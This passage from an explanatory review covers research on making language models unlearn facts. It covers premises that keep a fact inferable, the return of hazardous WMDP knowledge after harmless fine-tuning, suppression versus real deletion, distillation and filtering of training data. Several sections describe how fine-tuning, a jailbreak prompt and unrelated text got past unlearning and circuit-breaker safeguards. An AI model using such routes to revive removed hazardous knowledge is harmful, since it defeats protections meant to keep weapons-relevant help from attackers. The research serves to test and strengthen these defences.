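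Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating. If the rating drops from 5 to 2, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means unlearning changed nothing, and a negative score means the target became easier to infer. For comparison, they computed a direct version in which the judge saw only the target and the model's confidence in it, which is roughly what earlier tests of unlearning measured.

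Wei and colleagues tried to make a language model unlearn the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a complex in Toronto. They measured the model's uncertainty in bits, where 0 means complete certainty and 1 could mean an even split between two answers. Unlearning raised the uncertainty about this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so by the direct test it had worked. But the model's uncertainty was still fairly low for the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. From these, the judge could still infer the unlearned fact. The inference is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, because a company may own buildings that its best-known architects had no part in.

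Wei and colleagues tried five unlearning methods on both models. They either retrained all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They presented the targets either as plain sentences or as questions. In all 40 combinations the score was lower when the judge saw the supporting facts, and in more than half it was over 30 percent lower. But these percentages can be misleading, because many of the methods hardly worked even by the direct test. With plain sentences on Llama, no direct score exceeded about 0.2, so a large percentage drop could be a difference of a few hundredths.

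Here too, more effective unlearning tended to come at the expense of other knowledge. Wei and colleagues asked the models about 2,000 neighboring facts that did not support the targets, and counted how many answers stayed the same. Among the combinations that left at least 80 percent of these answers unchanged, the best effectiveness score was 0.585. Some combinations scored above 0.9, but one of them involved a Llama model in which more than 80 percent of the answers about neighboring facts had changed.

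A target fact can also remain inferable after the model loses most of the facts that support it. In one run on Llama, gradient ascent stopped the model from confidently affirming about 77 percent of the supporting facts, yet the effectiveness score was only 0.059, probably because some kernels were still intact. Facts the model held with little confidence also mattered, since unlearning looked more successful when Wei and colleagues gave the judge only the most confident links than when they included weaker ones.

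All of this relies on the judge. Wei and colleagues inspected its reasoning on 50 targets and found that it never brought in outside knowledge. Three doctoral students also rated the same 50 cases, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. The larger disagreements arose because the students tended to miss routes that the judge found when a target had 50 to 100 supporting links, and because the judge sometimes overlooked an inference that took several steps.

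### Finding the support and cutting it

These experiments show that unlearning the target usually leaves much of its support in place, so the obvious response is to unlearn some of the support too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on these experiments, built a three-stage method for doing this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They tested it on two recent models' knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. One of their examples is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which anyone can infer from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father. These two facts form a supporting path from Ron through Arthur to Ginny, and another path runs through their mother, Molly.

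The first stage searches for such paths without a database to guide it. The program starts by prompting the model for facts about Ron and lists every person or thing in the reply. A reply contains only some of the facts stored in the model, so the program also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates the network's internal activity into words. If "Molly" appears in the lens's output but not in the reply, the program adds her to the list. It then queries the model on whether and how each candidate is related to Ron, keeps the connections the model confirms, and repeats the process from each new person. At the last permitted step, it saves time by checking only whether the person it has reached is connected to Ginny.

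A chain of connections doesn't always support the target. Ron and Ginny both attend Hogwarts, but so do hundreds of children who are not their siblings. In the second stage, another language model checks whether the facts in each path together support the target. The program drops the paths that fail, along with any path containing a fact that the model under test fails to identify in multiple-choice questions, which offer four possible answers and the option "Unknown".

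The third stage chooses which facts to remove by calculating a minimum cut through the remaining paths, with each fact weighted by the model's confidence in it. If the Arthur and Molly paths were the only ones, the cut would remove one fact from each. The program then adds these facts to the target, and an ordinary unlearning method removes them all.

Confidence is easy to compute, but it is a questionable measure of how useful a fact is. A model can be very sure of a trivial fact and less sure of one that many users ask about, and this rule would then remove the more useful fact.

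To test the results independently of the search, Wang, Niu and colleagues had two other language models extract a reference map of 1,862 people and things and 4,122 relationships from all seven novels. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths in this map as targets. Their effectiveness score differs from the one in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, because it involves no rating of how inferable the target is. It asks whether each supporting path in the reference map has survived:

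- A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong, answers "Unknown", or has zero confidence in it.
- Otherwise the path scores (C_before − C_after) / C_before, where C is the model's confidence in the fact on the path that it is least sure of.
- The program averages the paths of each target, then averages the targets.

Suppose that after unlearning, the model gives the wrong answer when asked who Ron's mother is, so the path through Molly scores 1. The model still answers both questions about Arthur correctly, but its lowest confidence on that path has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, so this path scores 0.33. The average for the target is 0.67, but anyone who asks the two questions about Arthur can still infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The score would also be 0.67 if every target had kept one path out of three intact, and every target would then still follow from what the model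 knows, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that two thirds of the targets are safe.

### What else the model loses

Wang, Niu and colleagues compared three policies: unlearning only the targets, the targets and all the support the search had found, or the targets and the minimum cut. The figures below are for NPO combined with ordinary training on facts to keep. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of answers that stayed the same on questions about facts within three steps of a target, excluding the target and its support.

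| What the training removed | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: nearby answers kept | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all support found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, removing all the support broke nearly every path, but the model kept only about a fifth of its earlier answers, as it would have by picking one of the five options at random. It had therefore lost nearly everything it knew about this part of the novels. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so most of the damage was local. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many paths unbroken. It did much better on Qwen, where it broke or weakened most paths and changed only about one nearby answer in nine.

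Effectiveness means little without the other columns, because any wrong answer counts as a broken path, and a model that can no longer answer anything gets a perfect score. Two other results show this. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used either plain gradient ascent or plain NPO to remove all the support from Gemma, effectiveness was 1.000, but no nearby answer stayed the same and the model's score on a reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero.

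Unlearning the minimum cut was more effective than unlearning the targets alone for all five unlearning methods on both models. Some of that gain could have come from training on more examples, since the cut on Qwen increased the number of facts to forget from 100 to 236. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore enlarged the target-only set to 236 examples. With the method in the table, this alone raised Qwen's effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.716, and the minimum cut raised it to 0.883. About half of the improvement thus came from the amount of training and half from the choice of facts. The choice of facts also raised effectiveness by 0.033 to 0.065 with the other four methods, but with all five it made the model lose some nearby knowledge.

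Target-only training on Qwen also made the model less confident of the supporting facts, although none of them was on the list. Scores ranged from 0.555 to 0.839, depending on the method. The network apparently stores these relationships in a way that makes training against one disturb the others, as it did in Wu and colleagues' family. A developer can't rely on this side effect, though. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used LoRA instead of retraining all of Qwen's weights, target-only training gave negative scores with three of the five methods, meaning that the model had, on balance, become more confident of the premises. With the minimum cut, the LoRA scores ranged from −0.051 to 0.789.

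The measured damage to nearby knowledge is incomplete because the questions exclude every fact that supports a target. If the cut removes the fact that Arthur is Ron's father, a user who asks about Ron's father gets no useful answer, but the loss appears in the table only as a success. This is defensible when the experiment tests whether a method removes what it aims at. A developer deciding whether to ban a fact also has to count the lost premises, which for these 100 targets came to 132 extra facts on Gemma and 136 on Qwen.

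Shared facts cause similar trouble when developers unlearn whole documents. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine methods on documents that mixed unique facts with facts that also appeared in documents the model was supposed to keep. The methods often removed the original wording, but they either erased shared facts that should have stayed or failed to forget the unique ones completely. Camila's marriage record poses a similar problem because it is a premise of the forbidden fact, but the model also has good reason to know it.

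### Paths that the search misses

A minimum cut breaks only the paths the search has found. On Gemma, the search found and verified 1,376 supporting paths, while a search of the reference map yielded 2,794. On Qwen, the counts were 2,618 and 3,197. For 7 of the 100 targets on Gemma and 4 on Qwen, the search found no valid path, so the cut had nothing to remove. Without the Jacobian lens, which reads the network's internal activity, the search would have missed 24 targets on Gemma and 9 on Qwen. The lens helped more on Gemma, whose replies revealed less.

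The reference map is also incomplete. It holds relationships that two language models extracted from the novels and can't contain every clue that a clever reader might use. When a path is missing from both the search and the map, the cut doesn't remove it and the score doesn't reflect the failure. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* has a similar weakness, because it looks for support only among the people, places and things near the target in its database. So neither study can show that a target is no longer inferable, though both can show when one still is.

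Missed paths may also explain why the method did worse with longer lists. Wang, Niu and colleagues ranked the possible targets by how many supporting paths they had in the reference map, then unlearned the top 50, 100 or 200 from Qwen. Average effectiveness over the five methods fell from 0.991 to 0.915 and then to 0.729. The weakest method's score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The added targets had fewer supporting paths than the first 50, so they should have been easier to isolate. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of these paths, so more were left out of the cut.

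The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, so a developer could repeat it several times to collect different replies, though this would require more verification. More training is less promising. On Qwen, effectiveness rose mainly in the first two or three passes through the data and then leveled off, while nearby knowledge generally kept declining. With gradient ascent, the share of nearby answers that the model retained fell from about 0.92 to 0.74 over five passes.

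### Does the model itself still use the fact?

Experiments so far measure which premises the model retains after unlearning, but none test whether it can infer the unlearned fact from them. This hardly matters if the worry is misuse by people, who can combine the premises themselves. If the AI might use the fact in its own plans, a developer also needs to know whether the model will infer it from the remaining premises.

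In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning by asking the model indirect questions. For example, after a method had unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", they asked who Prince William's father is, which reverses the fact, and when Prince Charles's son has his birthday, which uses the fact as a step toward another answer. If the model answers correctly, it can probably still draw on Prince William's place in the family in some form.

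They trained a model on ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, then tried 13 existing methods of unlearning a quarter of it. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct wording the model reproduced. A comparison model trained only on the other three quarters scored about 50 on the reversed questions and 49 on those that needed an extra step. After unlearning, the models scored 82 to 97 on the reversed questions and 82 to 99 on the extra-step ones. A new method the researchers designed for the purpose did better on the reversed questions, with 74, but still scored 86 on the extra-step ones. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison to 15 methods.

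Those figures don't show how well the models had forgotten the original facts, so some of the high scores may reflect unlearning that failed on those facts too. A second, fairer comparison tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to write out its reasoning. The model scored between 56 and 63 on direct questions about the forgotten facts and between 72 and 76 on questions that needed an extra step, with a gap of 13 to 18 points for each method. A developer who checked only the direct questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

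The experiment can't establish whether this gap arises because models deduce facts after losing them. A model may know the birthday of Prince Charles's son because it has worked out again who the son is, because it never lost that fact, or because it learned the answer to the whole question during training. Only the first explanation involves closure. In the second, the method suppressed the fact when asked for in one particular way but left it available for other uses.

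Wang, Jing and colleagues found signs of such suppression. After one unlearning method was applied, a model called a fictitious author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a writer of travelogues. When they asked in slightly different words which genre he was best known for, the same model gave the original answer, French literature. Deduction isn't needed to explain this, because both questions were about the same fact. In models that had undergone gradient ascent, they also ranked every possible next word by its probability at each layer. The first word of the supposedly forgotten answer rose rapidly in the middle layers and still ranked high in the last ones.

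To isolate deduction, researchers would need a model that had never learned the target fact. They could train one on Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father, leave out every statement about whose child Wyatt is, and then ask it whose child he is. Balesni and colleagues' experiments with invented facts had roughly this design, and their models could usually combine two separately learned facts if they wrote out the steps. Unlearned models with intact premises could very likely do the same, but none of the four studies of unlearning tested this.

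If a model still states a fact after unlearning, the developer's next step depends on whether the model deduced the fact from other facts or the unlearning only suppressed it. If the model deduced it, the search for premises to remove missed one, and a better search might find it. If the fact was only suppressed, removing more premises won't help, since the model can answer without them. Further training may bring a suppressed fact back, even when the new training data never mentions it.

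## Why does unlearned hazardous knowledge come back after training on related material?

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after a little further training, often on other material. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights are secret, so a developer who relies on unlearning has to expect it. In several experiments, models that had unlearned knowledge related to weapons regained much of it after training on harmless text. Most of the evidence suggests that the models never lost the forbidden facts. This is a simpler explanation than the one the closure argument suggests, which is that the models deduced those facts from the harmless ones.

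### What WMDP asks a model to forget

Researchers often test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. A developer trains a model to unlearn texts on these subjects, then checks that it does badly on WMDP but about as well as before on general knowledge tests.

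Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge: general science, which a model should keep; expert knowledge that could contribute to an attack; and instructions for the attack itself. WMDP covers the middle level, with questions about precursors, close neighbors, or components of the dangerous knowledge. It leaves out the most dangerous facts because publishing them would help attackers.

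Asking about components relies on the same reasoning as contraction. Someone who lacks an essential component can't assemble the weapon, so a developer can try to remove the dangerous conclusion by removing its premises. This works only if every kernel loses a member. If a model can reach the same conclusion from textbook science, that kernel consists entirely of knowledge the developer wants to keep. A neighboring fact, however, need not imply the dangerous one. Li and colleagues use neighboring facts as a stand-in for facts they can't publish, and assume that a model that has forgotten the neighbors has probably forgotten the unpublished facts too.

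Li and colleagues note that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps an attack requires. They consider a low score more informative, since a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but relearning casts doubt on that inference.

People who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them, so even successful unlearning makes a model less useful to defenders. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. They also developed an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces something close to random noise in certain layers, while harmless text produces nearly the same activity as before. They reported that adversarial prompts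 did not bring the knowledge back.

### What harmless text brought back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether further training could recover unlearned knowledge that prompts had failed to recover. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to unlearn hazardous texts on biology and cybersecurity. They then fine-tuned the models on general background to 15 WMDP questions. GPT-4 had written this background from public articles, and any passage that answered a question directly was removed. The researchers then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The average score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2 after the fine-tuning, close to its score before unlearning. The other four unlearning methods in the comparison were vulnerable too.

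These grades probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The unlearned models often produced only repeated word fragments, so a model that had regained just the ability to write sentences would have scored higher. One answer from a relearned model was little more than a general essay on smart home security, and it still received a 6.

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, because the model only has to pick one of four options. After gradient ascent, a model answered 24.7 percent of them correctly, about the same as guessing. Training on the relevant background raised this to 47.8 percent, and training on similar background in German raised it to 43.8 percent. With meaningless text, the score was 25.1 percent. The subject of the added text therefore made a large difference, as we would expect if the model was reasoning from that text.

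### Deduction or lifted suppression

Such a result has two possible explanations. The model may have lost the fact during unlearning and then deduced it from the background text and its remaining knowledge. Or unlearning may have only suppressed the fact, leaving it in the weights, and the new training lifted the suppression.

The same question arises with Camila's family. If a developer makes a model unlearn c, that Wyatt is Camila's child, and a user then fine-tunes it on other family records, the model may start naming Wyatt again. It could have deduced c from h and f, which were in the new records. Or c could have remained in its weights throughout, and the fine-tuning only made it answer questions about the family again.

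Two experiments can help distinguish deducing the fact from recovering suppressed knowledge of it. One is to give the same training to a model that never learned the fact. This model has no suppressed knowledge to recover, but it should still arrive at the fact if it can be deduced from the added text and the model's other knowledge. The other is to retrain the unlearned model on text that has no bearing on the fact. If the fact comes back anyway, the model didn't deduce it from that text.

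Hu and colleagues reported the first kind of check for three other datasets, but not for WMDP. In one case, they trained a Llama 2 model to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the three main characters. The model again reproduced parts of the excerpt word for word, though nobody could deduce that wording from facts such as the characters' birthdays. The same facts didn't help a Llama 2 model that hadn't memorized the excerpt. The overlap between its text and the original was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after fine-tuning.

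In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. They then retrained it on only the beginning of each list, stopping at "Anthony", so the model never saw "Mark" during retraining. If the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in every test after the longest retraining. If the pair had appeared only once, the model never produced it. The researchers conclude that unlearning makes each word less probable but leaves the association between the words intact, so making "Anthony" more probable also makes "Mark" more probable.

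This loosely resembles the Recovery postulate, under which restoring a belief also restores the beliefs lost with it. But Recovery works by deduction from conditionals the reasoner kept, and "Mark" cannot be deduced from "Anthony". Recovery also concerns beliefs the reasoner really gave up.

Hu and colleagues found a more direct sign of suppression when they used RMU. Retraining on the background text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9 to 48.1 percent, close to the original 51.8, but the model's written answers hardly improved. When they first wiped the part of the network that RMU had altered, the same training raised the average grade for written answers from 1.89 to 4.84. Wiping weights can't add knowledge, so the altered part must have been blocking answers that the rest of the network could produce. The experiment doesn't show whether those answers came from old knowledge or from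 the new text.

### Facts that carry no information about each other

To rule out deduction, researchers need facts that don't help anyone work out the others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their experiment around this requirement. They began by defining what it would mean to remove a fact completely. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model on texts with that date and then unlearned it in the same way. If unlearning really removes the date, there should be no systematic difference between the weights of this model and those of the real one. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method:

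I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only if someone with unlimited skill could learn nothing about the answer by examining the model's weights after unlearning.

Closure makes this condition impossible to meet for some facts. If a model keeps h, f and r, its weights still determine that Wyatt is Camila's child, even if unlearning has erased every direct trace of c. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. Any information about such a fact left in the weights must be a trace of the fact itself.

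Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts and split the facts at random into two groups, T and V. Then they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, a model that answers the questions on V must have kept those facts in its weights after unlearning.

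The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four datasets. The first paired major events of the twentieth century with their years, and the second contained exam questions from subjects with little overlap. The third was a version of WMDP that left out questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. The fourth gave random birth years to invented people. Each experiment retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material the model should still know.

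Llama had learned the first three collections during its original training. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V in these collections back to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5 percent.

The 88 percent figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25 percent accuracy. If the original model gets 60 percent right, the retrained model gets 88 percent of that, or about 53 percent. It has still regained about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

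The result limits what the closure argument can explain. The year of one event doesn't follow from the years of 628 others, so the retraining didn't give the model premises that imply any fact in V. The developer could have removed every premise that seemed relevant, and the model would still have given the answer. Even when Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to retain fell to 25 percent, it recovered many of the dates after retraining.

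The evidence for WMDP is a little weaker. Deeb and Roger reduced the overlap between questions but could not guarantee that none remained, and a model may use general biology to answer a question in V. They also excluded questions about skills, where reasoning from other knowledge probably matters most. Still, their version of WMDP gave similar results to the other two collections, so most of the knowledge that came back in Hu and colleagues' experiment could have been suppressed rather than removed.

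The random birth years provided the control that Hu and colleagues' experiment on WMDP lacked. A Llama model that had never learned any of the birth years was trained on those in T and then got at most 31.2 percent of those in V right, which is not much better than guessing, given a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Retraining on some people's birth years therefore teaches a model almost nothing about anyone else's.

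When a model had learned the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them with RMU, retraining brought back much of the accuracy. With the other two methods, accuracy on V after retraining was less than 35 percent of the original model's, which may be little more than guessing. Facts that a model has just learned by fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts from its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse. If so, experiments with invented facts, including Wu and colleagues' fictitious family, may make unlearning look more effective than it is for the facts a developer would want to ban.

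Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect hidden knowledge by hiding some deliberately. They taught a model random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, but retraining on T quickly raised it to 83 percent. The test worked in this case, but it might miss facts that an unlearning method had suppressed one by one, each in a different part of the network.

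### Similar sentences about other people

Even if most of the knowledge was only suppressed, that doesn't explain why relevant text worked so much better than gibberish in Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject.

Their main experiment used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten of them, including the travel writer from the previous section, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then compared retraining on two sets of text. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors,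 in the same wording as the test questions.

Retraining on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about other authors restored names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none even with long retraining. This suggests that the model didn't have to deduce the names, since the questions about the same authors contain more clues to them. For example, they link Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti to Kuwait City, which together with the birthplace in the test question nearly determines the answer. The questions about other authors contain no information about him.

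The failure of the first set isn't strong evidence by itself. Its sentences go from the name to the birthplace, while the test goes from the birthplace to the name, and language models often can't reverse a fact they learned in training. The success of the second set is much harder to explain by deduction, because nothing about a writer from Taipei implies the name of one from Kuwait City.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause in the words that unlearning suppresses. Each answer begins with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and ends with a name. They compared how improbable each part became during unlearning:

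loss ratio = average loss on the stock phrase / average loss on the name

The ratio rose steadily, so unlearning mainly suppressed the phrase shared by every answer and affected the names much less. Training on other authors made the phrase probable again, and the forgotten names came back with it.

This explanation suggests a remedy. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the effect would not be concentrated on a single phrase. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer returned when the model trained on the other authors. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to know. Its answers about the remaining authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. However, these were invented facts learned by fine-tuning, the kind that Deeb and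 Roger had found easier to remove. Showing whether rewording helps with hazardous facts would require a similar test on knowledge from a model's original training.

Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier benchmark where relevant text had seemed to work best. Its relevant texts came in larger sets, so the models trained on them for more steps. When the researchers equalized the number of steps and scored each run at its best point, the advantage largely disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' result on WMDP, where gibberish restored nothing. The two experiments measured recovery differently, and we can't tell from either how much the subject of the training text matters in general. Even if the subject does matter,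 that wouldn't prove the model deduced the facts, because training on a subject could also lift the suppression of associated facts, as "Anthony" did for "Mark".

### When unrelated text repairs a model

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of retraining text. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive requests for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then retrained the model on some of the forgotten texts, on similar texts it was supposed to keep, or on unrelated text. The table's first column gives the size of the retraining text as a share of the forget set, and the others give accuracy on the forgotten texts.

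| Amount of retraining text | Forgotten texts | Similar texts to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last column is probably weaker evidence against deduction than it seems. Unrelated text can't supply premises about a particular abstract, but the unlearned model had probably lost far more than the forget set. At a slightly gentler setting, the same procedure cut accuracy on the texts it was meant to keep from 65.5 to 6.2 percent and left the model unable to do simple arithmetic. Much of the recovery may therefore have been the model regaining its general ability to predict text, which it needs for both abstracts and code. The experiment shows that a score of zero doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, but it can't show how many specific facts came back.

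The model also appeared to have lost the knowledge in every test that left its weights almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues reworded the questions, added a prompt meant to bypass safety training, showed the model five examples from the forget set, and stored its weights less precisely, but accuracy never rose above 0.03 percent. A developer who relied on such tests would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

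Xu and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on the forgotten texts before and after unlearning, using a distance measure that is zero for the original model. Unlearning raised the distance to 31.7, and retraining on unrelated text lowered it to 9.1, so the network moved most of the way back toward its original state without seeing the forgotten material. With a learning rate five times as high, which made each update change the weights more, recovery failed. Even training on the forgotten texts themselves raised accuracy to only 2.1 percent. Accuracy on the texts the model was meant to keep was equally poor, so it had lost nearly everything else along with the forbidden material.

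Only one method came close to lasting removal with a tolerable loss of accuracy on the texts to keep. It concentrated its changes on the weights that mattered most for the texts to be forgotten. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and on the texts to keep from 65.5 to 55.9 percent. Retraining on half of the texts to keep raised accuracy on the forgotten texts only to 46.9 percent. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they did not retrain on any of the forgotten texts in this test. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of those texts had been enough to restore performance.

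### Copying the model without its hidden knowledge

Fine-tuning tends to leave the old knowledge in place, so another approach is to move the wanted knowledge into a new network. Distillation, which companies already use to make smaller and cheaper models, trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student also learns the knowledge its teacher has suppressed.

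Lee and colleagues first tested the best result that unlearning could achieve. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical and the bilingual model behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because it had kept knowledge that no longer showed in its outputs.

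A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The results were similar for models that were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. These tests retrained the models on the forbidden material itself, so every model would have learned it eventually, and the evidence for hidden knowledge is how much faster some models learned it than others.

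In practice, a developer has no model that never saw the forbidden material, so the teacher has to be an unlearned model. Students of unlearned models still regained the forbidden skills much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the teacher was poor. For instance, RMU left the arithmetic model with only 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep and 6.8 percent on the forbidden ones, and that model's student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

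Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If θ is the model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are:

(1 − α)θ + αβN

The number α, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old network is replaced, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when both are 1, the result is a new random network. The damaged model is then repaired by training it to imitate its own outputs from before the damage. With a larger α, the forbidden knowledge was harder to bring back, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Only about 0.01 percent of the original training data had to be labeled as wanted or forbidden.

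The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with α set at 0.25. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on a test of general knowledge, and some existing methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015 percent of the model's original training data. A company with more text and computing power might do better, but Lee and colleagues have shown the full benefit only for small models with simple, easily separated skills.

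Distillation doesn't protect against deduction, because a student learns whatever its teacher still expresses. If the student learns who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, it can still deduce c, even if c itself was not transferred. The same problem applies to Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so a student that has lost multiplication but kept addition still has most of what it needs to multiply. Their small models didn't use addition this way, but a more capable model could multiply 7 by 4 as soon as a user explained that this means adding four sevens.

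## Does leaving the material out of training keep the fact out?

Filtering the training data tests closure more cleanly than unlearning does, because an unlearned model that answers a forbidden question may have deduced the answer or may never have lost it. To filter, developers use a program to find and discard documents on the forbidden subject, then train a new model on the rest. If the new model later states a forbidden fact, it inferred the fact, received it in a prompt or search result, learned it in further training, or learned it from a document the filter missed.

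### A model that never read about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages. Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. The strong version of the filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 percent of the web pages. In less strict versions, a classifier (a small network trained to sort documents) checked some or all of the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. Every version added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

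Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of the WMDP questions right without knowing any biology. Before testing their models, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that showed the model each answer separately and counted the one it rated most probable as its choice.

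| Test | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent on either biology test. The filtered model did no better than that when it couldn't compare the options, so its remaining advantage over guessing on the first test may come mostly from clues in the options. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and the average score on general tests was slightly higher with the gentler filters than with no filter.

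The filtered model was still trained on plenty of ordinary biology, and some of the missing facts may follow from it. The model apparently didn't infer them, but it was a weak reasoner by current standards, and in the second test it couldn't write out its reasoning. Even the unfiltered version, which was trained on the relevant papers, got only 36 percent right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a more capable model would infer what the filter removed.

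The results on further training are stronger. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the dangerous papers, or about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. This is what we would expect if unrelated text can revive only knowledge that a model already has.

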